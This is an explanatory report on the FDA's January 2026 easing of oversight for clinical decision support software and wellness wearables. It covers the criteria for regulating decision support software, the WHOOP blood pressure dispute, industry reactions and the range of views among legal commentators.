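# Reactions to the FDA's January 2026 easing of digital health oversight

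## What did the FDA change in January 2026?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, which can be software as well as hardware. On 6 January 2026, it published revised versions of two documents for companies on the limits of its authority over digital health products. One covers clinical decision support (CDS) software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The other covers general wellness products, which are low-risk products, such as fitness trackers and sleep apps, that people use only to support a healthy lifestyle.

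Both revisions let more products reach the market without premarket review, the FDA's assessment of a device before a company may sell it. The FDA changed how it interprets the statute and which products it has decided not to enforce it against, but the statute itself is the same.

### What makes a product a medical device

Whether a product is legally a device depends on its intended use. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as quoted in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The same hardware can therefore be a device in one product and an ordinary consumer good in another. The law firm Blank Rome, in *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, gives the example of a wearable with optical sensors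 and an accelerometer. The FDA does not regulate it if it advises the wearer on sleep quality, but it is a device if it uses the same sensors and data to detect sleep apnea, because sleep apnea is a disease.

Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the older statute. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the five kinds of software function that the section excludes: administrative support for a health care facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle with no relation to disease, electronic patient records, the storage, transfer or display of data, and certain CDS. The exclusion for CDS applies only to software that meets all of four criteria. In plainer words than those of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), they are:

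1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
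4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that meets all four criteria is "non-device CDS", and the FDA's device rules do not apply to it. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring a particular function back under those rules by issuing an order, after notice and a comment period, finding that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Under the FDA's interpretation, software that advises patients or caregivers fails Criterion 3 and remains a device.

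The criteria leave much undefined, such as how many readings make a "pattern" and how much a clinician must see to review the "basis" of a recommendation. The FDA answers such questions in guidance, which describes its current thinking but does not bind the agency or companies. Companies may take a different approach that satisfies the statute, but most still have a strong reason to follow guidance because it shows where the agency expects to act.

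The FDA also uses guidance to announce enforcement discretion, its choice not to enforce device requirements against a product that may still legally be a device. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that, for now, developers get the same result from enforcement discretion as from an exclusion written by Congress, but that the agency can withdraw its discretion later. The wellness policy relies on both. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), the statute excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, while hardware sold for the same purpose depends on enforcement discretion, as does any wellness product whose maker mentions a chronic disease. Blank Rome observes that if a blood pressure feature falls under the statutory exclusion, the FDA has no means of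 investigating whether its readings are valid.

### The announcement

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced the changes at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas and on social media the same day, according to Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026). He presented them as a way to promote AI, but the CDS document mentions AI only as one item in a parenthetical list, and the wellness document does not mention it. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes him as saying "Let's let the market decide" about products whose makers do not claim medical grade. *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, quotes him as wanting regulation to move "at Silicon Valley speed". He also promised in his video to keep "a clear lane for medical-grade products", according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit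 the market*.

On Fox Business that day, Makary went further than his agency's text. He said that companies whose device or software simply provides information can do so without FDA regulation, and that the only stipulation concerns claims of being medical grade. The law firm Blank Rome replied that "that is not what the new language says". The firm is right, because the wellness document sets several other conditions and the CDS document is not about medical-grade claims.

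The FDA issued both documents in final form without a draft or prior comment period. Gonzalez and Newberger call this unusual for revisions that make more than minor changes to policy, and *New 2026 FDA Wellness Guidance Provides Broader Exemptions* (2026), from the insurer Medmarc, describes it as out of line with the agency's own good guidance practices. By contrast, the FDA released a first draft of the previous CDS guidance in December 2017 and a revised draft in September 2019 before finalizing it in September 2022. Anyone may still comment on the 2026 versions, but the agency warns that it may not act on comments until it next revises the documents.

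In the same two days, the FDA withdrew a third document, on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, which had adopted principles from an international forum of regulators. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) notes that the agency gave no reason at the time and that the document had never changed what companies had to submit. The CDS guidance still refers readers to the international version.

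### Decision support software, criterion by criterion

The 2022 guidance is the baseline for any comparison. The firm Innolitics preserves its wording in a transcript, misleadingly headed *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022).

**Criterion 1** changed least. In 2022 the FDA defined a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. In 2026 it added that separate point-in-time measurements, such as the vital signs a nurse takes at each visit, generally do not amount to a pattern, and that the relevant signals come from continuous or near-continuous measurement. Gonzalez and Newberger regard this as clarification, since the earlier text already acknowledged a continuum between one sample and a constant stream. The examples at the end of the document show roughly what counts as a pattern. Software that analyses hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate readings fails Criterion 1. Software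 that uses daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings to predict a hospital admission for heart failure is also a device, but the FDA does not list Criterion 1 among the criteria it fails, and the document treats unmentioned criteria as satisfied.

The FDA broadened **Criterion 2**. In 2022 it counted a patient's data as medical information only if clinicians ordinarily discuss that kind of data when they talk about care. Developers had trouble knowing what clinicians normally discuss, and new kinds of scores or measurements were at a disadvantage because they were new. The FDA now asks whether the information is used in, or relates to, the patient's care. Information that clinicians don't commonly discuss can qualify if well-understood and accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and consensus documents, support its relevance.

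Most of the substantive change concerns **Criterion 3**. In 2022 the FDA held that software failed this criterion if it gave "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", because such software directs the clinician rather than merely supporting a decision. The agency counted risk scores as specific outputs, along with any statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. It was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system, and argued that clinicians are more likely to accept a suggestion shown alone than one shown in a list. The rule gave developers who wanted to avoid device regulation a reason to list other treatments even when only one made sense.

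Under the 2026 text, software with a specific output still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The agency also deleted the sentence on risk scores, and several of its examples of software now under enforcement discretion are risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger could not see why the FDA chose enforcement discretion when it could have interpreted the criterion more broadly, which would have made the software non-device CDS.

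The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The closest it comes is an example of diagnostic software that may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The phrase is also hard to apply to risk scores, because a clinician does not choose a 12 per cent chance of a heart attack over other options. Honigman, in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026), takes the FDA to mean that a score can be the only clinically reasonable output. Such software gets no premarket review, so the developer is the first to judge whether the phrase applies.

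Honigman also noticed that the FDA had dropped two examples from its 2022 list of regulated software. One identified patients with a possible opioid addiction from their history, prescriptions and location. The other recommended a specific chemotherapy drug based on a diagnosis and a biopsy result. The firm presumes that both now fall under enforcement discretion. The FDA seems to have gone further with the chemotherapy software. Its examples of non-device CDS, which needs no enforcement discretion, now include a reworded version that tells the clinician a patient belongs to the population for which the FDA approved a given drug.

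The FDA now asks for less disclosure under **Criterion 4**. It used to recommend a summary of the "logic or methods" behind a recommendation. It now recommends a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user, and lists logic or methods as things the summary could include. It also advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger think this will please companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, which had found the 2022 expectations close to impossible to meet.

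The requirement still has some effect. Developers should describe the data behind the software and the results of its validation studies, which test whether its outputs are accurate enough for their intended use. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It remains a device because the developer does not adequately disclose which inputs the program uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove a given recommendation.

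The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias and time pressure from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. It kept the definition of automation bias word for word, along with the warning that the bias grows when a clinician has to act urgently, for which it cites a 2004 paper by M.L. Cummings on time-critical decision support. Sheppard Mullin overstates the change when it treats the move as a removal and concludes that it frees more software from regulation. The FDA did delete the passage on the particular danger of a single answer, which would have been hard to reconcile with its policy of tolerating single answers.

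Gonzalez and Newberger see no practical effect in the move, because software that failed Criterion 3 for its automation or urgency was already a regulated device, and failing Criterion 4 as well doesn't change that. But the placement of time pressure does matter for the new enforcement discretion policy, which covers software that fails only Criterion 3. Because time pressure falls under Criterion 4, a program that scans records for sepsis and sounds an alarm stays under FDA oversight, even if its one recommendation is clearly appropriate.

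### The cardiovascular example

The FDA's first example of the new policy is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The software passes Criterion 1 because it uses a finished test result rather than a raw signal. It passes Criterion 2 because clinicians understand and accept all four inputs. It fails Criterion 3 because a risk prediction is a specific output. It passes Criterion 4 if the clinician has the time and information to review the prediction. If so, Criterion 3 is the only one it fails, and the FDA chooses not to regulate it.

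If the developer adds data on genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction, the software fails Criteria 1 and 2, according to Faruq and Deoras. It fails Criterion 1 because the FDA treats genetic sequences as patterns, and Criterion 2 because data without established relevance don't count as medical information. Enforcement discretion then no longer covers the product, and the developer must meet the ordinary device requirements.

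If the inputs stay the same but the software instead predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it fails Criterion 4, because a clinician facing a possible heart attack tomorrow is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. Gonzalez and Newberger ask what time frame would be long enough. The FDA gives no figure, but it lists a prediction of death 90 days after a lung transplant as acceptable, so the boundary lies somewhere between one day and three months, at least for software that informs planning.

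Faruq and Deoras work through six more examples in the same way, two of them with two variants each.

| Software the FDA leaves alone | Variant it still oversees | Criterion the variant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan for cognitive impairment, from diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences | Also analyses PET scans | 1 |
| One specific antibiotic, from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
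| Draft report with a diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself | 1 |
| | Uses information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources | 2 |
| One or more likely diagnoses, from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images, waveforms or other signals | 1 (and it directs the clinician's judgement) |
| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Care pathway for acute back pain after trauma or in another emergency | 4 |
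| Risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements | 4 |
| | Uses images, genomic data or other sources not well accepted for the purpose | 1 and 2 |

The variants differ from the originals in the data they use, the standing of their sources or the urgency of the decision, but not in accuracy. Under Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers describe their validation results to clinicians, but it sets no minimum level of performance. For products under enforcement discretion, it does not review those results before sale.

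### Wearables that report blood pressure, oxygen or glucose

A general wellness product must be intended by its maker only for general wellness, and it must present a low risk. The FDA recognises two kinds of wellness purpose. A product may promote fitness, sleep, relaxation, weight management or the like without mentioning any disease. Or it may link a healthy habit to a chronic disease in cautious terms, for instance by claiming that exercise "may help to reduce the risk of" high blood pressure. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without specific regulatory controls.

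The version of the policy from 2019 left it unclear which body measurements could count as wellness information. Covington describes a patchwork in which the FDA accepted blood oxygen readings as wellness but required clearance for blood pressure monitors, and in July 2025 the agency sent the wearable company WHOOP a warning letter over its blood pressure feature. The new text opens the category to non-invasive sensors that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability, on six conditions:

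- The product does not pierce the skin and is not an implant.
- It involves no technology that may endanger people in the absence of specific regulatory controls.
- Its maker does not intend it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention or treatment of a disease.
- Its maker does not intend it as a substitute for a device that the FDA has authorised.
- Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management.
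- It shows no values that mimic clinical ones, unless testing by the manufacturer or peer-reviewed literature has validated them.

A wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to help its wearer judge activity and recovery qualifies if its blood pressure values are validated. So does a sensor for elite athletes that tracks lactate, haemoglobin and electrolyte balance during exercise.

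A product loses this status if its label, advertising, screens or functions refer to a specific disease or diagnostic threshold. It also loses the status if it gives treatment guidance, sends alerts that recommend a particular clinical action, or is described as clinically accurate, medical grade, or for screening or monitoring a disease. Covington sees a difficulty for honest manufacturers, who must validate clinical-looking values but may not tell customers that the values are clinically accurate.

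FDA officials clarified several details at an online town hall on 11 February. There are no specific requirements for validation. A manufacturer can run its own tests and keep the results private, though the agency may then ask for a summary. A wearable with an inflatable cuff may qualify, depending on its use. Products that mention a chronic disease in the cautious form described above are not covered by the new sensor policy, so the maker of a blood pressure wristband cannot also advertise that it helps people live well with hypertension.

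The new text lets a wellness product suggest a visit to the doctor when a reading falls outside the range for general wellness, and the officials also explained how it may do so. For example, a product may notify a user whose resting heart rate reaches 100 beats per minute, an accepted clinical threshold for tachycardia (an abnormally fast heartbeat). It may say that the rate "was high over the past few days" and suggest checking with a doctor if that is unexpected. It must not display the clinical threshold, name the condition, or use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal.

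For products covered by the policy, the FDA does not intend to examine whether they are devices or whether they comply with the rules for devices. The manufacturer need not seek premarket review, register with the agency or list the product, and the FDA will not check its labelling or manufacturing quality system against device standards. The agency also will not enforce the duty to report injuries to which a device may have contributed. A company that sells a faulty blood pressure wristband as a wellness product therefore has no enforced obligation to tell the FDA about the fault. Officials confirmed at the town hall that the agency will not enforce cybersecurity requirements for these products either. The FDA cautions that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

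### The reissue of 29 January and the puzzle of the glucose sensor

The FDA reissued the CDS guidance on 29 January, superseding the 6 January version that Makary had announced. In a history table on the last page, the FDA describes the change as a minor correction that deletes a reference to time-critical decision-making on pages 13 and 14, to make those pages consistent with the 6 January update.

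The 29 January correction removed the last reference to "time-critical" from the section on Criterion 3. Two days after the original release, Gonzalez and Newberger had noted that the FDA had deleted all but one of those references. The corrected text also changes a cross-reference under Criterion 4, which no longer includes time-critical software among the things that fail Criterion 3. In March, Faruq and Deoras confirmed that time pressure was no longer part of Criterion 3 but still counted under Criterion 4. Urgent software fails Criterion 4 in either version, so the reissue did not change which products the FDA regulates. The law-firm alerts of early January describe the earlier text and are out of date on that one point of wording.

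The wellness document is harder to interpret. Its eighth example is a wearable that uses tiny needles to estimate blood glucose, so that people without diabetes can see how they respond to food. The FDA accepts that the marketing makes a wellness claim, but says the wearable is "not a low risk general wellness product" because the needles penetrate the stratum corneum, the outermost layer of the skin.

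Some early commentators reported the opposite. On 7 January, both Al-Faruque and Akin Gump wrote that the FDA would treat a minimally invasive glucose wearable as a wellness product if it was not for diabetics or pre-diabetics. Medmarc agreed, reasoning that a microneedle goes no deeper than the stratum corneum, the outermost layer of skin. Covington read the example as excluding such a device from the wellness category. So did Loeb & Loeb in *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) and Blank Rome, whose footnotes show that its lawyers were working on their analysis on 8 January.

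The evidence does not settle whether the FDA quietly corrected the example within a day or two, or whether several people misread it. The example would be easy to misread, because it appears under a heading for products the FDA does not regulate and the sentence that excludes the wearable comes at the very end. Misreading is a weaker explanation for Medmarc's account, which reads like a paraphrase of a sentence that the document does not contain. But the document is still dated 6 January and has no record of a revision, and none of these commentators mentions having seen two versions.

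Officials repeated at the February town hall that microneedle sensors are invasive and fall outside the policy. But they said software that takes readings from a separate, regulated glucose monitor and turns them into wellness advice may qualify as a general wellness product.

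## Why did device makers and software developers welcome the change?

The public welcome came mostly from companies that sell wearables. WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, had more at stake than most because the FDA had been telling it since May 2025 that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. A WHOOP spokesperson applauded the new wellness policy and expected it to "help resolve long-standing uncertainty" about the line between wellness and diagnosis, according to MedTech Dive's *FDA exempts more wearable, AI features from oversight*.

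Oura, which makes a sensor ring, was just as pleased. Its chief medical officer, Ricky Bloomfield, called the policy "a pivotal milestone in the evolution of personal health technology" in a company post. Three weeks earlier its chief executive, Tom Hale, had complained in the *Wall Street Journal* that makers of wearables had to either trim a feature to fit the wellness category or keep it whole and accept slower development. Hale wanted a third category, "digital health screeners", for products that warn of possible high blood pressure or sleep apnea without diagnosing either condition. The FDA did not create that category, and Oura claimed only that its vision had moved a step closer.

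The Consumer Technology Association is the trade body that runs the Las Vegas show where Makary spoke. René Quashie, its vice president of digital health, told Fierce Healthcare that members had long complained of red tape and of confusion between medical and wellness products. He predicted "a slew of innovative tools" on the wellness side within two years. He was not troubled by the lack of a comment period, because he thought the agency was talking to health technology companies more than it had under past administrations.

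AdvaMed, a medical device trade association with more than 600 member companies, does not appear to have published a reaction. Its *Q4 2025 Report* (2026), written for members about the months before the announcement, suggests that its priorities besides tariffs were negotiations with the FDA over the next user-fee agreement and the de novo pathway, the route to market for a new type of device with no existing equivalent. AdvaMed complained that the FDA authorises a much smaller share of de novo submissions than of others. It was asking for better review rather than less of it. Its digital health leaders include people from Oura and from Dexcom, whose glucose sensors remain regulated, so one guess is that AdvaMed has been silent because its members may not all gain from the new policy.

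Makers of clinical software were even quieter. The January reports by MedTech Dive, Fierce Healthcare and Al-Faruque quote none of them, and the only industry representative quoted on the subject is Quashie, who speaks for consumer electronics. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, wrote that industry would "undoubtedly" find the new text encouraging, but that is a reporter's prediction. ConsumerAffairs' *FDA relaxes rules for wearable health devices* reports that technology companies and start-ups praised shorter development times and lower barriers to entry, but names none of them. It also said the policy would take effect later in the year, although the policy was already in force.

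### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP introduced Blood Pressure Insights in May 2025. The wearer calibrates the band once against an ordinary cuff. Each morning, WHOOP then estimates systolic pressure (when the heart beats) and diastolic pressure (when it rests) from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow patterns during sleep.

FDA staff met WHOOP on 15 and 27 May, and the company set out its legal position in a letter of 2 June. In late June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a House committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables. Less than a month later, the FDA issued its warning. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) juxtaposes the two events.

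The FDA explained its reasoning in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July. A product's intended use depends on its maker's objective intent, which the FDA may infer from the design and the circumstances of sale as well as from the maker's words. WHOOP intended the feature to estimate blood pressure, which the FDA called "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension". The agency therefore concluded that WHOOP intended the feature for diagnosis, despite its disclaimers. It added that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels never mentioned diagnosis.

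The FDA also cited WHOOP's marketing and design as evidence against the company. On its website, WHOOP promised "medical-grade health & performance insights" and stated that "higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep". The app showed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge. Some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, which the FDA took as proof that the disclaimers did not work.

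The FDA also wrote that even if the feature did count as wellness, it would not be low risk, because a falsely low reading could reassure someone who has hypertension. If a cuff at the doctor's office then showed high pressure, the patient and doctor might blame nerves, an effect called white coat hypertension. Treatment would come late or never, which could lead to stroke, heart attack or kidney failure. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so the patient might have no other warning.

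Within days of the FDA's warning, WHOOP argued in *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* that it did not intend the feature to diagnose or treat anything, and that the 21st Century Cures Act therefore excluded the feature from the definition of a device. It told its members that it had trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 people and checked the results against clinical readings, and that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. In *WHOOP Update*, a thread on its members' forum, it accused the agency of "overstepping its authority". Will Ahmed, the chief executive, added that the feature had been well received in more than 50 markets, Athletech News reported. A month after the warning, the company was still refusing to switch the feature off, according to Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*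 (2025).

Karow (2026), a medical device consultant, thought in *WHOOP, There It Is* that the FDA's "inherently associated" theory was too broad, since weight is just as closely associated with diagnosing obesity, yet anyone can buy a bathroom scale without the FDA's involvement. She also objected that the agency gave no detail on how many people were misusing the feature. But she criticized WHOOP too, for using the phrase "medical-grade," for requiring a medical cuff, which suggested a medical function, and for selling the feature only in its top subscription tier, alongside features the FDA had cleared as medical. Her comparison with scales is a stronger reply to the "inherently associated" theory than to the fallback argument, because few people with a dangerous condition would put off treatment because of a wrong weight.

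The FDA abandoned the theory in its January 2026 guidance, which lets non-invasive sensors report blood pressure as wellness information under certain conditions. Covington calls this a "course correction" and wonders whether any measurement is still too clinical ever to count as wellness. Blank Rome expects the FDA not to act again against a feature solely because its reading can indicate a disease the maker never mentions.

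The fallback argument no longer holds either, because the FDA now accepts that such a wristband can be low risk. The condition that manufacturers validate values that look clinical most directly addresses the danger of a falsely low reading. Martinez (2026) reports in *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?* that engineers at Duke University object that the FDA set no minimum standard for this validation.

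Some of the FDA's specific objections still applied, however. A product marketed as medical grade still falls outside the wellness category, and for that reason Blank Rome concluded in January that WHOOP's feature did not yet qualify. Karow found soon afterwards that the company had dropped the phrase but changed little else. She also thought the guidance left open whether a gauge could use colours. In February FDA officials ruled out colours that mark a reading as abnormal, which is close to the agency's objection in July.

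It is less clear how much WHOOP contributed to the policy change. Brian Scarpelli of the Connected Health Initiative, an industry group, and Nate Beaver, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, told Fierce Healthcare they believed the guidance was related to the warning letter. WHOOP had also bypassed the FDA and appealed to Kennedy. Karow had been fairly confident that the appeal would fail and admitted in January that she was wrong, but she offers no direct evidence that it influenced the FDA.

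The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026 with its *Closeout Letter* (2026), citing the updated guidance and unspecified changes WHOOP had made to the product and its labelling. The FDA "does not intend to enforce" device requirements for the modified feature, and the decision applies only to that version. WHOOP kept its feature, but the FDA did not concede the company's legal argument that the feature was never a device.

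Ahmed called the closeout "a major development" and said that many experts had advised him to remove the feature, SGB Media reported. SGI Europe describes the outcome as a precedent for other makers of wearables. The outcome shows them how the agency applies the policy, but the letter covers only WHOOP.

### The campaign against the 2022 guidance

Software developers had been fighting the FDA for longer. On 6 February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the agency to withdraw its 2022 guidance. The coalition includes software developers, clinical societies, health care providers and patient groups, according to its lawyers at Epstein Becker Green. It argued that the guidance regulated clinical practice, which is outside the FDA's authority, and exceeded the limits Congress set in the Cures Act, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. MedTech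 Dive reported that the coalition specifically asked the FDA to confirm that software may recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and to stop automatically treating software as a device when a decision is time-critical.

Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition arguing that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment, according to BioWorld. On 17 April 2024, Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote to then FDA commissioner Robert Califf that the guidance "threatens to undermine the effective use of these tools" (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). He also thought it departed unacceptably from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

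Seven members of Congress later complained to the head of the FDA's device centre that the guidance did not reflect the agency's usual risk-based approach, according to Fox's *Lawmakers ask CDRH to revisit its CDS guidance*. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA in Trump's first term, warned that treating advanced analytical tools as devices could "impede or even block" their integration into electronic medical records, RAPS reported. The agency nevertheless restated its position in questions and answers on 20 December 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*.

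The most practical complaint was that developers had an incentive to list several options when only one made sense. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told the health department that the earlier guidance encouraged developers to produce unranked lists, reducing the software's projected time savings for clinicians from 35 per cent to under 15 per cent. The 2026 text would not help the foundation's own example, software that warns of sepsis within 24 hours and recommends immediate antibiotics, because it is urgent enough to fail Criterion 4.

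Not every developer objected to the 2022 guidance. Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to find heart conditions in electrocardiograms, told MedTech Dive that the guidance was helpfully clear. The FDA regulates both kinds of product under either version, so these developers had less to lose from a strict reading.

In January 2026 the coalition got roughly half of what it had asked for: some tolerance of single recommendations, but no relief for time-critical software. The agency conceded little on the legal point on which the coalition and Cassidy agreed, because it relaxed its enforcement of Criterion 3 but not its interpretation. Medmarc nonetheless observes that the new version has not provoked the kind of backlash the old one did.

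### Are launches faster and cheaper?

The main commercial argument is that companies can launch sooner and spend less if they skip premarket review. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) describes an easier "path to market". None of the company statements estimates the savings, so the best way to test the argument is to look at what companies did.

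Samsung is the clearest example. It had offered blood pressure monitoring on its watches in other countries since 2020, and it brought the feature to American users on 31 March 2026, twelve weeks after the guidance. The launch announcement from Samsung (2026) does not mention the policy. A few days later, in an email quoted in Android Authority's *Samsung brings BP monitoring to Galaxy Watches in the US* (2026), the company said that the feature needed no FDA clearance and was in line with the wellness policy, "including updates published in January 2026". Samsung has not said it was waiting for the change, but the feature reports systolic and diastolic pressure, as WHOOP's did, and would have needed clearance under the position the FDA took in July 2025.

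Oura pursued both FDA clearance and the wellness route for its blood pressure features. In October 2025 it was seeking clearance for a feature that estimates how likely a wearer is to have high blood pressure, MedTech Dive reported. When it announced its Ring 5 the following year, a tool to reveal hidden hypertension was still in a study and still headed for FDA regulation. Oura planned to release a separate wellness feature that June to track blood pressure patterns at night, according to MedTech Dive. The wellness route was faster, but the feature shows no systolic or diastolic numbers and can only nudge the wearer to see a doctor "with careful wording". Hale had complained about much the same trade-off in December.

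It is harder to tell how much time the FDA's own review adds. WHOOP describes a "multi-year effort" to get its electrocardiogram feature cleared, but does not separate the agency's review from the company's own development and testing. The review of Apple's hypertension notification took less than nine months. Karow dates the clearance to 11 September 2025, and the FDA's file number shows that Apple submitted it that same year. If that is typical, much of any time saved comes from companies no longer having to prepare studies and paperwork for the agency.

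Several other products appeared at about the same time but did not result from the policy. The Daily Upside's *Wearable Wellness Devices Dominate CES as FDA Loosens Rules* lists a glucose monitor from SenSura and blood pressure devices from the Chinese companies Dreame and J-Style, all unveiled at the Las Vegas show that week. Their makers must have developed them before the guidance came out. OpenAI must also have already developed the version of ChatGPT for health professionals that it released two days after Makary's announcement.

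No known launch of clinical software has as strong a link to the guidance as Samsung's. That is weak evidence that none exists, because developers under enforcement discretion don't have to list their products with the FDA.

### Predictability for investors

Makary made this argument himself when he said on Fox Business that "investors want predictability, and that's what we're going to give them", as Al-Faruque reports. The WHOOP letter had left the industry confused about which claims it could make, according to Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy*.

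A company can now look up whether a blood pressure wristband is acceptable, which it could not do in 2025. But the FDA reversed itself in under six months and without consultation, and could do so again, since much of the new freedom rests on enforcement discretion. Karow still finds much unclear about how an app may present its readings. WHOOP also sets an awkward example, because it kept selling its feature for eleven months under a warning letter and ended up with permission, while Apple and Aktiia, a Swiss start-up with its own blood pressure monitor, went through review. The claim remains a forecast, since neither Makary nor the companies offered investment figures to support it.

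### Small firms and wider access

Lower barriers should in principle help small firms most, since the cost of a submission is a heavier burden for a company with one product. But the evidence for this is thin. ConsumerAffairs doesn't name the start-ups it mentions, and the first visible beneficiaries were WHOOP, Oura and Samsung. Samsung already had FDA authorisation for its sleep apnea, electrocardiogram and irregular rhythm features, so it could clearly manage a review. It could also offer blood pressure readings to owners of every Galaxy Watch since the Watch4, more people than any start-up can reach. Aktiia, which obtained clearance, now competes with rivals that have none, though unlike them it can market its monitor for medical use.

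The case for wider access is stronger, at least if access means getting a reading. Kennedy wrote on X that wearables can help Americans "proactively take charge of their health" and avoid expensive interventions. Many Galaxy Watch owners can now see blood pressure estimates. They still need to buy an upper-arm cuff and recalibrate the watch every 28 days, so the feature supplements conventional home monitoring.

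Wellness products may not be intended for the people who have the most to gain from them. Samsung opened its launch announcement by saying that 119.9 million American adults have high blood pressure and warning about heart disease and stroke, then stated that the feature is not for preventing or diagnosing high blood pressure. This is in tension with a policy under which a product can lose its wellness status if its advertising refers to a specific disease. It also makes the health benefit hard to judge, because Samsung promotes the feature by citing a disease that it says the feature is not meant to address.

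## How far did health lawyers think the change went?

Most of the detailed commentary on the January guidances came from law firms, which disagreed about how much had changed. Covington wrote that the CDS document "does not represent a fundamental deregulatory shift". Cooley called the CDS edits incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, and Honigman said neither document was a wholesale revision. Ropes & Gray, by contrast, saw "a significant expansion" of the technologies the FDA will leave alone. Gonzalez and Newberger, on Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's FDA Law Blog, saw a "more expansive reading" of the CDS exemption and a "pendulum swing" on wearables.

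The firms disagree less than these phrases suggest, partly because they were describing different documents. Covington's verdict covers only decision support. In *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, Covington lawyers Danzis and Dworkin (2026) describe the FDA as retreating, on wearables, from the idea that some measurements are inherently medical, which is much the same observation as the pendulum swing. Gonzalez and Newberger regarded some of the decision support edits as mere clarification.

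They also measured the change differently. Covington looked at what the FDA still regulates, such as software that supports urgent decisions. Ropes & Gray looked at what companies can now sell without review, and wrote that the FDA had kept its core approach to CDS while leaving many more products alone. The FDA deleted a sentence on risk scores, a small edit that can have a large effect because doctors use risk scores in almost every specialty.

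The Congressional Research Service, which writes for legislators rather than clients, concluded in *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) that the FDA had clarified and "somewhat" expanded the wellness category. "Somewhat" seems to understate the change for blood pressure wearables, given the FDA's reversal on WHOOP.

### Safety and the academic critics

Gonzalez and Newberger were unusual among the firms' lawyers in asking whether the FDA had "to some extent, prioritized innovation over patient safety". They agreed that the agency had sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software, but they worried about software that gives clinicians risk scores or likely diagnoses without having been properly validated. Their firm advises device companies, so they had no obvious commercial reason to raise the point.

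In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) wrote that the FDA had relaxed "key medical device requirements" and that research had to keep up with deployment. Both work at the University of Maryland School of Medicine, Goodman as an epidemiologist and Morgan as a physician who studies AI.

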